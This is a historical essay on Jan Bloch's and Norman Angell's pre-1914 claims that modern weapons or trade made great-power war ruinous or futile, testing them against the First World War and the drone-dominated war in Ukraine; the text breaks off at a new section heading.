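# Predictions before 1914 that modern weapons or trade would prevent great-power war

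## What Bloch and Angell claimed, and the Europe they wrote for

In the two decades before the First World War, two writers with no military or diplomatic rank told a large public that war between Europe's great powers no longer made sense. Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker who had made his money in railways, argued in 1898 that modern rifles and artillery, and the expense of keeping millions of men in the field, would turn any such war into a ruinous stalemate. Norman Angell, an English-born journalist in Paris, argued in 1909 and 1910 that modern wealth rested on credit and trade, so a conqueror would find nothing worth taking. War began in August 1914 and lasted more than four years. People mostly remember Bloch and Angell for saying that it could not happen, which is unfair to Angell and only partly fair to Bloch. Others have since made versions of both arguments about nuclear weapons and, more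 recently, artificial intelligence.

### Europe after 1871

The great powers were the states able to fight a general European war: Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Russia and, though weaker, Italy. Two of them had last fought each other in 1870–71, when Prussia and its German allies beat France in seven months, founded the German Empire and annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine. France wanted the provinces back. The other continental powers copied the Prussian way of raising armies, in which young men served for a few years and then passed into a reserve that the government could call up within days. In 1870 the Germans had kept no more than half a million men in France. Bloch estimated in *Is War Now Impossible?* that by the late 1890s they would mass more than a million on their front at the start of a war, and that a war between the two alliance blocs would put over ten million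 men under arms.

Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed the Triple Alliance in 1882, and France and Russia responded with their own alliance in the early 1890s. Britain stayed outside both blocs until it settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, and the resulting Triple Entente did not oblige it to fight. Because Bloch wrote before these settlements and Angell after, Bloch had in mind a continental war between the two alliances, while Angell kept returning to a German invasion of England. Between the two books, Germany began building a battle fleet and Britain set out to outbuild it. Bloch was already complaining, before most of that naval spending, that the nations wasted £250 million a year preparing for war.

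The same states did a great deal of business with one another. Most of the large trading countries fixed their currencies to gold, so a merchant in Hamburg could settle a debt in London at a rate he knew in advance. British investors lent on every continent, and French savers held a large share of the Russian government's debt. Germany bought part of its wheat from Russia, one of its most likely enemies. Bloch thought that only Russia and Austria-Hungary could still feed themselves without imports. Economic interdependence means that states would lose heavily if their trade, credit or supplies from one another stopped. By then it was an everyday fact for bankers and grain dealers, but not necessarily for foreign ministries.

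### The banker

Bloch (1836–1902) grew up in a large, poor Jewish family in Radom, in the Russian-ruled part of Poland. According to Janiak-Jasińska's *Bloch, Jan Gotlib* (2017), he moved to Warsaw at fourteen and worked as an office boy and then a bank clerk, before going to St Petersburg, where he helped build the railway from the capital to Warsaw. He came home a millionaire and opened a bank. He also presided over the Warsaw Stock Exchange from 1873 to 1885 and wrote well-received studies of railways and Russian public finance.

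Bloch encountered war largely as a problem of supply. He had observed the Russo-Turkish War of 1877–78, dealt with the Ministry of War over railway construction, and sat on a committee that prepared Warsaw for a siege. From the 1880s he read large amounts of military literature, consulted staff officers of several armies, and paid for firearms trials on training grounds. He published the results as a serial in *Biblioteka Warszawska* in 1893 and 1894, and expanded them into the six volumes of *The Future of War* in 1898. The English edition of 1899 contained only the last volume, a summary, with a long preface in which the London journalist W. T. Stead recorded his conversations with Bloch.

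Military reactions to the work were mixed. Bloch said the Tsar passed it to his Minister of War, whose council of experts found some mistakes but recommended it for all staff officers. According to Farrugia (2013), in *Failure of Imagination?*, most German officers thought Bloch a dilettante, and the military historian Hans Delbrück called his treatment amateurish. Bloch defended his views before the Royal United Services Institution in London in July 1901 but had little effect on the officers present. Peace societies were more receptive and used his figures freely.

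Bloch's largest public success was helping to bring about the first Hague peace conference, which Tsar Nicholas II called and which met in the summer of 1899. Farrugia credits the book with helping to win the Tsar over, though the cost to Russia of matching its neighbours' new artillery gave the Tsar another motive. Bloch attended as an observer and lobbied for a court of arbitration and an agreement on disarmament, alongside the Austrian peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner and the Frenchman Frédéric Passy. The delegates founded a Permanent Court of Arbitration, to which states could bring disputes if they chose, but agreed on no limit to armies or fleets. Bloch had also hoped the conference would lead to an inquiry by soldiers and economists into whether a great war could still settle anything, and he was sure they would conclude that it could not. He spent his last years planning a museum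 of war and peace in Lucerne, which opened six months after his death.

### The journalist

Angell (1872–1967) was born Ralph Norman Lane. As a young man he worked in the American Southwest as a prospector, cowboy and homesteader, and from 1904 he managed the Paris edition of the *Daily Mail*. Heilbrunn's *The case for Norman Angell* recounts that London publishers rejected his manuscript on the irrationality of war, saying the public had no interest in the subject. Angell then paid a firm to print it as a pamphlet, *Europe's Optical Illusion*, in 1909. An enlarged version appeared the next year as *The Great Illusion*.

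McMaster University's *Sir Norman Angell, a Lifelong Proponent of Peace* puts sales of *The Great Illusion* at two million copies in twenty-five translations, but does not say how many were sold before the war. The 1913 American edition gives a better idea of early demand. It lists fifteen British printings and new editions, counting the pamphlet, in the three years to November 1912. King Edward VII read the book. Readers in England and on the Continent formed study circles to discuss it, and one of these, the Cambridge University War and Peace Society, planned to test the theory in debate before promoting it.

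Lord Esher, a member of the Committee of Imperial Defence, and Arthur Balfour, the former Conservative prime minister, took up Angell's book. With their support, the industrialist Sir Richard Garton set up a foundation to pay for Angell's work. Ceadel (2015), in *Angell, Ralph Norman*, explains that their interest was partly strategic, since they hoped the book would convince Germany's fleet-builders that conquest was unprofitable. Angell obliged these patrons by declaring that he would not cut Britain's defence budget "by a single sovereign" until everyone had accepted his thesis. In 1912 he left newspaper work to argue the case full time, and he won the Nobel Peace Prize for 1933.

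Angell seems not to have read Bloch. At the end of 1910 Alfred Fried, the Austrian pacifist who had founded the German Peace Society, scolded Angell for ignoring his predecessors, Bloch in particular.

Neither man's central idea was new. Stead reminded Bloch that Lord Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* had already imagined war ended by "vril", a force so destructive that a child could annihilate an army by pressing a button. Rudyard Kipling had written to Stead that war would stop once someone invented a machine sure to kill half the combatants in every battle. The commercial argument was older. Richard Cobden, the manufacturer who led the campaign against Britain's tariffs on grain, told audiences from the 1840s onward that free trade would draw nations together and remove their reasons for keeping large armies. Bloch added tables and weapon ranges to the military argument, while Angell extended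 Cobden's argument by describing what modern credit would do to an invader.

### Three claims

Readers then and since have tended to confuse three claims. The ruin claim is that a great-power war would ruin everyone who fought it, including the winners. The futility claim is that even a complete victory would not bring the victor the gains it fought for. The restraint claim is that, because war is ruinous or futile, governments will not start one.

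None of these claims implies another. A short colonial campaign might cost little and win nothing, a war of survival might wreck a country and still be worth winning, and people do ruinous and futile things. The outbreak of war in 1914 by itself refutes only the restraint claim. Judging whether Bloch or Angell was right about cost or futility requires looking at the fighting and the peace treaties.

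Bloch argued mainly about the cost of a war in which the large nations committed all their resources. He excluded colonial expeditions and what he called frontier brawls, and he set aside small states because they could not fight without a great power's permission. He expected defenders' fire to stop attackers from closing, so the armies would dig in. The outcome would then depend on the civilians behind them, whose food and patience would run out. The war would end, he thought, in bankruptcy and social revolution, even for the victor.

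Bloch also made a kind of futility argument, but it differed from Angell's. He argued that nobody could win, comparing war to a court of last appeal that had become too slow and expensive to deliver a verdict. He added only in passing, and only about Russia, that no territory its armies could reach would repay the cost of even a victorious war.

In *The Great Illusion*, Angell (1910) supposed the opposite case, in which Germany won outright and occupied London, and asked what any German would gain. An invader who seized private property, he argued, would bring down the credit on which its value rested, and his own country's credit with it, while an invader who left property alone would have conquered for nothing. Angell applied the same reasoning to tribute, trade and colonies, and even to ideals, since a conqueror could not stamp out the language and law of a Canada or an Australia. In this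 argument ruin results from looting, not from trenches or machine guns, so the argument would apply, if it holds at all, even to a war that lasted three weeks. Evidence that battles could be decisive would weaken Bloch's case but not Angell's, so the two books are less alike than their shared reputation suggests.

### Did either of them say that war could not happen?

The English title of Bloch's book invites the charge, but Bloch did not choose it. Stead wrote in the preface that he had replaced the original title because he thought Bloch's thesis was that there was no war to come. The translator later called the new title "contradictory and easily falsifiable" and said that the English publishers had forced it on Bloch. Farrugia builds on this to argue that readers, not Bloch, concluded that war would disappear. Janiak-Jasińska, by contrast, writes that Bloch trusted in the rationality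 of human decisions and concluded that a war so dangerous to mankind could not break out.

In the same volume, Bloch claims both that war will not happen and that it could happen but would be ruinous. He tells Stead, "There will be no war in the future". When Stead objects that the whole argument assumes people will fight, Bloch replies that he does not deny that nations may plunge themselves into a series of catastrophes. By "impossible" he means that a modern state cannot carry a war through to victory on the battlefield, or survive the attempt with its society intact. He offers a more accurate statement of his thesis, that war has become impossible "except at the price of suicide". Twenty pages later he returns to the stronger claim, telling Stead that states cannot wage such a war at all, "for no nation willingly commits suicide".

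Stead described these talks as a free rendering, so a single phrase from them is weak evidence of Bloch's views. Bloch's own preface, which follows them, is more reliable and more cautious. He writes that everyone can see modern war is ruinous, but that this is "no sufficient guarantee" against a sudden outbreak, even one that the participants themselves do not want. He cites Francis Bacon's remark that folly has a wider field of action in the world than reason. Yet he ends the preface confident that war will eventually become impracticable, and that the only open question is when governments and peoples will recognise it. Farrugia is right about the preface but rather generous about the conversations. Bloch shifted between claiming that a war could not be won and claiming that none would be started, and he did not always notice the difference.

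Angell's claim was more consistent. In the preface to the American edition of October 1913, he summed up his argument as "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile". This does not appear to be a retreat after three years of being misread, because the opening of the 1910 edition, as Farrugia quotes it, carries the same thesis. In that opening, Angell also called it an economic impossibility for one nation to seize or destroy another's wealth, which a hasty reader could easily mistake for a claim that war itself was impossible.

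*Disillusioned by the Great Illusion* (Wyne, 2014) collects Angell's denials that he had called war impossible. In a letter to the press in March 1913, Angell wrote that he considered war between Britain and Germany not merely possible "but extremely likely". When the *New York Times* declared in May 1915 that events had exposed his fallacy, he replied within two days that he had never written a book to prove war impossible. The 1913 letter is stronger evidence than the 1915 reply because he wrote it before the war gave him a reason to defend his reputation. Still, he caused some of the confusion himself by writing hastily and too emphatically. The most popular version of his argument came from the historian Barbara Tuchman in 1962. She had him reason that no nation would be foolish enough to start a war because war had become unprofitable, which is the restraint claim he had spent years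 disowning.

The only evidence against this is a remark Angell is supposed to have made in 1914: "There will never be another war between European powers". It flatly contradicts what he had written the year before. Wyne takes it from an article that Heilbrunn published in September 2013, and names no speech, letter or newspaper in which Angell said it. No original from 1914 has turned up. The quotation may yet prove genuine, since Angell was capable of contradicting himself and Ceadel finds "notable inconsistency" throughout his career, but it is poor evidence until someone produces the source.

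Esher came closest in this circle to making the restraint claim in public. According to Heilbrunn, he told audiences at the Sorbonne and among senior British officers that, because of growing economic ties, armed conflict "becomes every day more difficult and improbable", but Heilbrunn gives no reference for the quotation. The Sorbonne lecture can be dated from the Evening Post's *War and Peace Lord Esher at Paris University* (1914), which carried a telegram about it at the end of March, four months before the war. According to the telegram, Esher also urged Britain and France to conclude a full alliance.

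Even Esher had reservations, which he had set out at Cambridge in December 1912. In *Modern War and Peace*, Esher (1912) told the students that men are governed mainly by passion and only occasionally by reason, and that economic forces do not direct policy from day to day, any more than a sense of profit and loss governs a gambler. He said that disarming on the strength of Angell's theory would be a national betrayal. The Spectator (1912) described him as generally agreeing with Angell but unwilling to relax military preparations. In the same lecture, though, Esher thought it a good moment for the doctrine in Germany as well as in Britain, and he considered the division of Europe into two armed camps to be, on the whole, some guarantee of peace. He was judging how likely war was, and he was wrong, but one war refutes such a judgment less easily than it refutes a claim that war cannot come.

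### What the restraint claim needs

War being ruinous or futile is a reason to expect peace only if governments recognize this and act on it. Bloch and Angell both knew that governments did not yet do so.

Bloch supplied some of the best evidence against it. When Stead remarked that nations do not always count the cost before they fight, Bloch agreed and gave the American Civil War as his example. By his figures, the United States could have bought the freedom of every slave for £160 million, but instead fought a war that cost £1,000 million. He recalled only one recent attempt by a European government to study how its people would eat during a modern war. A French minister named Burdeau appointed a committee of economists, but the army objected and the inquiry lapsed. Bloch thought rulers treated war as most people treat death, as something inevitable and better not dwelt on. He also doubted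 that argument alone would teach them. When Stead brought up Kipling's machine, Bloch agreed that such weapons would end war, but only after mankind had experienced them, and he expected "terrible bloodshed" until then.

Angell relied on persuasion. He held that much of the motive for aggression came from a mistaken belief that conquest enriches the conqueror, and that the motive would fade as the belief did. He thought educated opinion might bring this about in time, and never claimed that the work was far advanced. The American naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, reviewing the book in 1912, replied that the danger of war came mainly from the temper of peoples, who disregard their own interest once roused. A British officer, Major C. E. Webber, had made a similar objection to Bloch in 1901, arguing that governments with excited newspapers behind them would not rely on the common sense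 of their neighbours. Both men allowed that governments might see the cost of war clearly, but denied that this would be enough to prevent it.

Webber's mention of neighbours raises a further difficulty, which Angell had conceded when he refused to cut the defence budget. A government that fully accepted the argument of *The Great Illusion* could still have to arm, and perhaps to fight, as long as one strong neighbour believed that conquest was profitable.

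## Firepower and the deadlocked battlefield

Bloch based his military case on the claim that modern weapons would keep infantry from crossing the last few hundred yards to the enemy. Infantry had traditionally won battles by closing with the enemy and driving him off with the bayonet, or the threat of it. Bloch expected the war to become one of attrition instead, in which each side tries to wear down the other's men, food, money and morale.

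### The fire zone

Bloch put the magazine rifle first. It let a soldier fire half a dozen shots without reloading, and Bloch reckoned that an infantryman of the 1890s could fire twelve times as many shots a minute as one in 1870. Narrower cartridges also weighed less, so soldiers could carry more of them. Russian soldiers each carried 84 cartridges against the Turks in 1877 and 170 twenty years later.

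The new bullets also flew flatter. To hit a distant man with an older rifle, a soldier had to estimate the range and aim high, and the bullet passed over everyone in between before dropping on its target. The new bullet left the barrel so fast that it travelled almost level, about five feet off the ground, and by Bloch's figures it could hit anyone standing in its path for 660 yards. A soldier who misjudged the distance, or hardly aimed, might still hit somebody.

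Smokeless powder helped the side that stayed still. The old powder had covered battlefields in smoke, which spoiled the defenders' aim and gave away their position. With the new powder, a man behind a hedge could see the attackers clearly without being seen. Bloch expected armies on the march to discover the enemy only when their men began to fall.

Artillery had also improved. An ordinary shell broke into 19 to 30 pieces in 1870 and into 240 by the 1890s. A shrapnel shell, which bursts in the air and showers the ground with bullets, now threw out 340 missiles instead of 37. Using a Prussian general's statistics, Bloch estimated that if 10,000 men advanced 2,200 yards in loose order against a fortified position, the defending guns would fire 1,450 rounds at them, scattering 275,000 bullets and fragments. About one in 27 of these would hit someone, making 10,330 hits, more than one for each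 man.

Bloch used the term "fire zone" for the ground that men in a trench could sweep with their fire. He expected both armies to dig in wherever they met, since nobody could stand in this zone for long. A man in a trench exposed only his head and hands, which Bloch put at an eighth of his height, while an attacker exposed his whole body. Outflanking the defenders would not help much, because a small company with magazine rifles could hold off a larger force until reinforcements arrived. Defenders who gave way would retreat slowly to new trenches. If they repelled an attack and then counterattacked, they would have to cross the same ground and take the same losses. Bloch therefore imagined two armies facing each other across a belt a thousand paces wide, both claiming victory.

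### The arithmetic of an attack

In the example Bloch gave Stead, 400 men attack a trench held by 100 men, across a fire zone 300 yards wide. The defenders put 336 of the attackers out of action, leaving 64 to fight 100 defenders who are fresh and under cover. Bloch concluded that an attacking force ought to outnumber the defenders by at least eight to one.

The example supports ratios from a little over four to one to a little over six to one, depending on how losses change with the size of the attacking force, but does not by itself give eight to one. The attackers in the example lose 84 per cent of their men. If a larger force lost the same share, 625 men would have to set out for 100 to arrive. This is close to a figure in Bloch's book from French statisticians, who estimated that 637 attackers were needed for every 100 defenders just to reach charging distance without being outnumbered,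 and 800 to reach the trench on equal terms. But if the defenders are already firing as fast as they can at men they can see, they will hit about 336 however many come, and 436 attackers would be enough. The true number probably lies between 436 and 625, since a thicker crowd is easier to hit but nobody can fire faster than his rifle allows.

The calculation also leaves out anything the attackers might do to suppress the defenders' fire. Bloch expected the two sides to have equally good artillery, so either the attacker's guns would lose the opening duel or each side's guns would destroy the other's, and the infantry would have to advance without support. But armies with equal numbers of guns along a whole frontier can have very unequal numbers on any ten-mile stretch, and the attacker chooses where to attack. A Prussian general named Janson had already proposed massing more artillery than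 the defender had, moving infantry forward in the dark to dig in within rifle range, and assaulting the next day. Bloch described the plan fairly but dismissed it because he thought the infantry would find no cover and because Janson himself doubted that it would usually work.

Bloch also assumed that supplies would last and that the defenders would stay calm. When Stead suggested that fast-firing armies would run out of ammunition and have to fall back on the bayonet, Bloch replied that there was always plenty of powder and shot. Other critics told him that frightened men shoot badly. He gave them a better answer, saying that a soldier could rest his rifle on the edge of the trench and fire it level without aiming, and the flat trajectory would carry the bullet into the attackers. This would make up for poor aim, but it would not help if the men were hiding at the bottom of the trench when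 the attack arrived.

Bloch's weapons figures need some caution. He told Stead that French artillery was at least 116 times deadlier than the batteries of 1870, and moments later that a battery was 12 to 15 times as potent as in 1870. According to his book, the lower figure measures the power of the guns. It comes from a French officer's estimate in 1891 that each shot was five times as effective and that guns fired two to two and a half times as many shots, though this multiplies to between 10 and 12.5. The higher figure also includes the growth in the number of guns, so it describes the whole French artillery, and Bloch was wrong to apply it to batteries. Even then, the two figures agree only if France had eight to ten times as many guns as in 1870. Elsewhere in the same chapter he says that the power of artillery had grown forty times. Bloch admitted that the figure of 116 was only of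 theoretical interest, because multiplying the losses of 1870 by it would give more casualties than any army had men. His argument required only a large increase in firepower, and few officers denied that this had happened.

### What soldiers answered

The Russian general Mikhail Dragomirov insisted that cold steel would always decide a battle in the end, and condemned the part of Bloch's book that said otherwise. Bloch replied that bayonets and swords had caused only one per cent of German deaths in the war of 1870–71. This weakens Dragomirov's argument less than it seems to, because defenders often run or surrender when a bayonet charge is about to reach them, so the charge can succeed with few deaths by bayonet. The better question was whether the attackers could get that close.

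Two colonial wars soon provided evidence. At Omdurman in the Sudan, in September 1898, the Mahdist army charged a British and Egyptian force across open ground. Carlson (2008) reports in *From Spion Kop to the Somme* that 11,000 attackers died and 16,000 were wounded, against 48 dead and 382 wounded on the other side, and that no attacker got within 300 metres of the British line. Carlson credits the Maxim machine gun. Bloch thought the magazine rifle had mattered more, which suggests that he underrated the machine gun. Either way, European officers could attribute the result to the Mahdists' older weapons and massed charges.

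They could not say this of the Boers, the Dutch-speaking settlers of southern Africa, who went to war with Britain in October 1899. The Boers had modern rifles, machine guns and artillery, and hid their trenches well. They had won a string of victories by the end of December, and Bloch's admirers felt that the war had proved him right. But according to an article in War on the Rocks, the British brought in reinforcements and attacked again in February 1900, and the Boers could do little to slow them. Within months the British had taken Pretoria, though guerrilla fighting went on until 1902. The British by then had far more men, and plenty of open country where they could ride around the trenches. Neither side would have these advantages in a war between France and Germany, whose armies were similar in size and could fill the frontier. The Boer victories of 1899 were therefore a better guide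 to a European war than the British recovery of 1900, but this was not obvious at the time.

Historians disagree about how much the British army learned from the Boer War. Carlson argues that its senior commanders treated South Africa as an anomaly, and that after 1904 they remembered only what suited them. Risio (2005), in *Building the Old Contemptibles*, argues that the war led to a thorough reform of training and doctrine, and that by 1914 British units fought about as well as comparable French or German ones. Jones (2009), in *The influence of the Boer War (1899-1902) on the tactical development*, finds that lessons from South Africa shaped infantry, cavalry and artillery tactics up to 1914. Risio and Jones have the better case on tactics. But although the British learned to shoot, dig and spread out, they did not accept Bloch's conclusion that attacks would fail.

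The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 seemed to prove him wrong. Japanese infantry repeatedly attacked Russian trenches protected by machine guns and barbed wire, and took them. In the preface to *Tactics*, the German officer William Balck complained that the Boer War had confused ideas about infantry combat, but said the war in Manchuria had confirmed the lessons of 1870. He also thought it had proved that infantry needed the bayonet to dislodge determined troops.

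Bloch, who had died in 1902, could have drawn a different lesson from the same campaign. The siege of Port Arthur lasted about five months, and the Japanese suffered some 60,000 casualties. The battle of Mukden lasted nearly three weeks and caused around 160,000 casualties across both sides, yet the Russian army retreated without being destroyed. Observers paid more attention to the attacking side's victory. Jonathan Bailey finds that officers who studied the war criticised Bloch for ignoring the human spirit, and that "the moral is to the physical as three to one" became their mantra. In his view, this led them to neglect the obvious lessons about organising and applying physical force.

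French doctrine went furthest in relying on morale. Jouko's *Tulta päin!* describes how, in the decade before 1914, the French army planned attacks in which superior morale would make up for weaker equipment. Courage does matter in crossing a fire zone, because men who lie down halfway will never reach the trench, and the Japanese had shown that an army willing to take very heavy losses could sometimes get across. But the doctrine treated morale as a substitute for suppressing the defenders, and courage did not make the attackers harder to hit.

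### The Western Front

In August 1914, French infantry attacked in Lorraine and the Ardennes, and about 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August alone. Jouko blames the failure mainly on the volume of enemy fire. Theatrum Belli's *Août 1914*, which draws on the papers of General de Castelnau, calls it too simple to blame the doctrine of all-out attack, and puts much of the responsibility on a disastrous plan by the French command. Both explanations can be true, since the plan sent the men to the wrong places, where enemy fire killed them.

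The armies did move at first. The Germans marched through Belgium almost to Paris before the French and British turned them back on the Marne in September. Each side then tried to outflank the other to the north until they reached the sea, and by November trenches ran from the Belgian coast to Switzerland. Bloch had described this sequence well when he told Stead that the slaughter would be worst at the beginning, because troops would try to fight in the old way, and that stalemate would follow.

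Bloch also expected them to "abandon the attempt for ever" after such a lesson, but they did not. The German attack at Verdun in February 1916 began a ten-month battle that caused about 700,000 casualties on the two sides and ended with the front a few miles from where it had started. On the Somme, the British suffered 57,470 casualties on 1 July 1916, including 19,240 dead. When that battle ended in November, the British and French had advanced about seven miles at the deepest point, and total casualties on both sides had passed a million. Bloch had foreseen two armies unable to get at each other, but they went on attacking for years, at a rate of loss he had thought no army would accept.

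The worst day is an unrepresentative sample, however. In their *Introduction* to a set of studies of wartime armies, Philpott and Boff (2019) point out that on the same 1 July the French attacked next to the British with overwhelming success, and that one British corps beside them also did well. These troops crossed similar ground against the same enemy, but the French had more heavy guns per mile of attack and faced weaker German positions. Bloch's calculation that 100 defenders would hit 336 attackers left out the effect of artillery, and it no longer held once the guns had smashed a trench or driven its garrison underground.

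By 1916 attackers with enough guns could usually take the first trench, and often the second, but they struggled to get further. The defender brought up reserves by train, while the attacker's men walked forward over ground that their own shells had churned up. Shellfire cut the telephone wires, so generals a few miles back did not know where their troops were. The infantry soon went beyond the range of their guns, met fresh trenches and stopped. The deadlock owed as much to railways and broken telephone lines as to the fire zone. Bloch had built railways, but he said little about how quickly they would bring up a defender's reserves to seal a gap.

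The deadlock also depended on having enough men to fill the line. The Eastern Front was more than twice as long as the Western Front, and the armies held it more thinly. Soldiers there had the same rifles and machine guns, but in May 1915 German and Austro-Hungarian forces broke through the Russian line near Gorlice, in what is now southern Poland. By September they had driven the Russians back as much as 300 miles. Bloch was therefore wrong about whether armies could advance in the east, but even that victory did not force Russia out of the war, so he was closer to right about whether a battle could end the war.

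### Where Bloch missed

Bloch thought that a well-defended modern fortress would take at least 120 days to capture. The forts around Liège, which the Belgians had built to block a German invasion, fell in less than two weeks in August 1914. Those at Namur lasted a few days, and Antwerp fell in about twelve. Heavy German and Austrian howitzers dropped shells through concrete roofs designed to withstand smaller ones. Przemyśl, an Austrian fortress in Galicia, held out for 133 days in its second siege, but it fell because its garrison ran out of food. Oddly, Bloch did not allow for better guns in his estimate, though he had done so in almost every other part of his argument.

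Bloch also expected disease to kill more soldiers than the enemy did, as it had in most earlier wars. He said that in 1870–71 four times as many had died from sickness and exhaustion as in battle. This was wrong for the German army, which lost roughly twice as many men to wounds as to illness. Vaccination, clean water and better field hospitals later widened the gap. On the Western Front, enemy fire killed several times as many British, French and German soldiers as disease did. Disease still killed more men than combat in poorer armies, such as the Ottoman, and influenza killed a great many American troops in 1918.

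Bloch was half right about officers. He predicted that sharpshooters would kill most of them within weeks, and that armies without leaders would turn into mobs. Junior officers did die at a higher rate than their men, and Britain had lost much of its original regular army by early 1915. But the armies promoted sergeants, gave commissions to clerks and schoolteachers, and kept fighting. The closest any army in the west came to becoming a mob was in the spring of 1917, when soldiers in about half of the French army's divisions refused to attack again after a failed offensive. Most of them refused in an orderly way and were still willing to hold their trenches.

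Stead was right about ammunition shortages. Every major army ran short of shells in the first winter, and in 1915 the shortage helped bring down the British government. But armies did not go back to relying on the bayonet, as Stead had supposed they might, because they still had enough rifle and machine-gun cartridges to hold a trench.

Bloch's largest mistake was about which weapons would matter. He expected rifle calibres to shrink until each soldier carried 575 cartridges, but the armies of 1914–18 kept roughly the calibres they already had. Artillery caused most of the casualties. Bloch had calculated that 100 hidden sharpshooters could put a battery out of action in four minutes from 1,100 yards, but he assumed that the gunners would be in view. After 1914 gunners fired from behind hills at targets they could not see, while an observer or an airman corrected their aim. Bloch listed balloons,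 cameras and field telephones among the new aids to war, but not aeroplanes, which did not yet exist, or tanks, which were first used on the Somme in September 1916.

### How movement returned in 1918

Armies broke the deadlock by combining weapons that had each failed on its own. German attacks began with a short, very heavy bombardment. *Collections* (2021), a history blog's account of trench warfare, explains that it was meant to drive defenders into their dugouts and confuse them, not to destroy every position. Many of the shells fell on roads and batteries well to the rear, so that reserves could not come up and guns could not fire back. The short bombardment also did less damage to the ground the attackers had to cross and gave the enemy little warning. Small groups of picked infantry with grenades then slipped through the weak places and left the strong ones for the troops behind them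 to surround.

The Germans used this method on 21 March 1918 and advanced up to 40 miles in a little over two weeks, further than anyone had managed in the west since 1914. They lost about 240,000 men and did not take the railway centre at Amiens, whose capture would have split the French from the British. In August the Allies attacked near Amiens. They had located most of the German guns in advance, from aerial photographs and the sound and flash of their firing, and hit them in the first minutes without the usual ranging shots. Infantry followed close behind a moving curtain of shells, with more than 400 tanks to crush the wire and deal with machine guns. The Allies advanced up to eight miles in a day, then attacked in one place after another until the armistice in November.

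The political scientist Stephen Biddle, in his book *Military Power* (2004), calls this way of fighting the "modern system". Attackers spread out, use the terrain for cover and move in small groups that make their own decisions, while artillery and machine guns keep the defenders from shooting. Defenders also spread out, in several lines with reserves behind them. Biddle argues that more powerful weapons mainly harm troops who expose themselves, so skill matters more than the number of bullets a gun can fire. By this reasoning, Bloch's figure of 336 depends on men walking upright across 300 yards towards defenders who are not under fire.

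Bloch was right that a frontal attack on unsuppressed trenches would fail, as many attacks in the first three years of the war did, but he was wrong that no one would find a solution. He warned Stead that his figures on firearms might be out of date before they were printed, yet he assumed that each improvement would help the defender and that tactics would not change.

But the new methods alone do not explain the return of movement in 1918. Philpott and Boff argue that armies had been changing fast since 1914, and that opponents countered each innovation so quickly that the changes prolonged the stalemate. The Allies could keep advancing after August partly because the Germans had used up many of their best troops in the spring, while American divisions were arriving every month. Losses remained heavy even when the armies were moving, and the British alone lost more than 300,000 men between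 August and November. For a government deciding in 1914 whether to fight, Bloch's forecast would have been a good guide to the next three and a half years, when the war did most of its damage.

### Drones and deadlock in Ukraine

The war Russia began against Ukraine in February 2022 has revived the question. Riddle's *Can the Russia-Ukraine War Transition to Maneuver Warfare?* reports that neither side has moved the front very far in three and a half years. According to Re: Russia, the Russian army took at most 4,000 to 5,000 square kilometres in twelve months of attacks in 2025, less than one per cent of Ukraine, and suffered more than 400,000 killed and wounded, or about 100 for every square kilometre. Frank Sobchak, a retired American colonel interviewed in RFE/RL's *Ex-US Army Colonel Says Ukraine War On The Cusp Of An AI*, compared the war to the static fighting of the First World War.

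Drones now do most of what Bloch expected of the rifle. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, whose author visited the country in October 2025, reports that vehicles can barely move within 15 kilometres of the front. Re: Russia describes a dead zone up to 20 kilometres wide, compared with the thousand paces Bloch imagined. It says neither side can break through because drones will spot any large force gathering for an attack, and it will be hit first. The attackers of 1918 depended on massing men and guns at one point unnoticed, which drones have made very difficult.

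Drones only partly explain the deadlock. SCEEUS's *Strategic positional deadlock* agrees that the deadlock favours the defender, but adds that both Ukraine and Russia are short of men. Many Ukrainians of military age have emigrated, and Russia risks public anger if it calls up large numbers. An army without reserves could not exploit a gap in the line even if there were no drones overhead.

The front has also moved more in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* reports that Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February. It largely credits Ukraine's expanded use of drones, some of which now strike supply lines 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front. Ukraine gained ground several times faster per day than Russia had on average in 2025, though the area was only about a twentieth of what Russia had taken that year. The Hoover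 Institution reports that by mid-2026 Ukrainian ground robots were carrying out thousands of missions a month, and units were increasingly using them to take ground as well as defend it. A robot costs roughly $24,000, so a commander can send it across a fire zone where he would hesitate to send men.

Analysts differ on what might end the deadlock. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, doubts that aerial drones will stay dominant, because countermeasures are developing quickly. Riddle proposes using many more drones and timing their attacks together, much as gunners and infantry learned to do in 1918.

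## Long war, hunger and revolution

Bloch expected a deadlocked war in which every great state would be like a besieged city. Millions of men would leave the farms and factories just as imports stopped. Governments would spend far more and collect less, so they would borrow and then print money. Prices would rise, factories would close, and unrest would start in the industrial districts, which grew the least food and had the most socialists. Bloch wrote that these pressures would sooner or later "veto" any attempt to carry on.

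### Bloch's sum

Bloch based his estimate of the cost of war on the 10.4 million men the five continental powers would put under arms, 5.1 million in the Triple Alliance and 5.3 million in France and Russia. At eight shillings a day for each man, the total was £4.16 million a day, which he rounded down to £4 million, or £1,460 million a year. By his figures, one year of the next war would cost more than all the wars in Europe from Waterloo in 1815 to the end of the Russo-Turkish War in 1878, which had cost £1,250 million.

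Bloch told Stead that this money would cover only the soldiers' food. But in his book he gives almost the same figure, £4.2 million, for the entire daily cost of the war, and adds that the true cost would probably be much higher. His estimate was high for its time. The French journal *L'Avenir Militaire* predicted that France would spend about £400,000 a day, while Bloch estimated more than £1 million.

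Even so, Bloch's estimate was far too low. The historian Hew Strachan, quoted in Danny Reviews' *Financing the First World War*, puts the direct cost at $147,000 million for the winners and $61,500 million for the losers. Over 51 months, that is about $133 million a day, or £27 million at the pre-war exchange rate. Inflation explains part of the difference, and Bloch left out Britain and the United States. But Britain alone eventually spent more than he had expected all five powers to spend together. According to NatWest Group's *Supporting government borrowing, 1914-18*, British defence spending rose from £74 million in 1913 to £2,400 million in 1918, or £6.6 million a day (nearly £3 million at 1913 prices).

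Bloch counted only the men whom governments would call up at the start, but they kept calling up more, and over 60 million eventually served. His allowance of eight shillings a man also left little for artillery shells, which became the largest single expense on both sides.

### How governments paid

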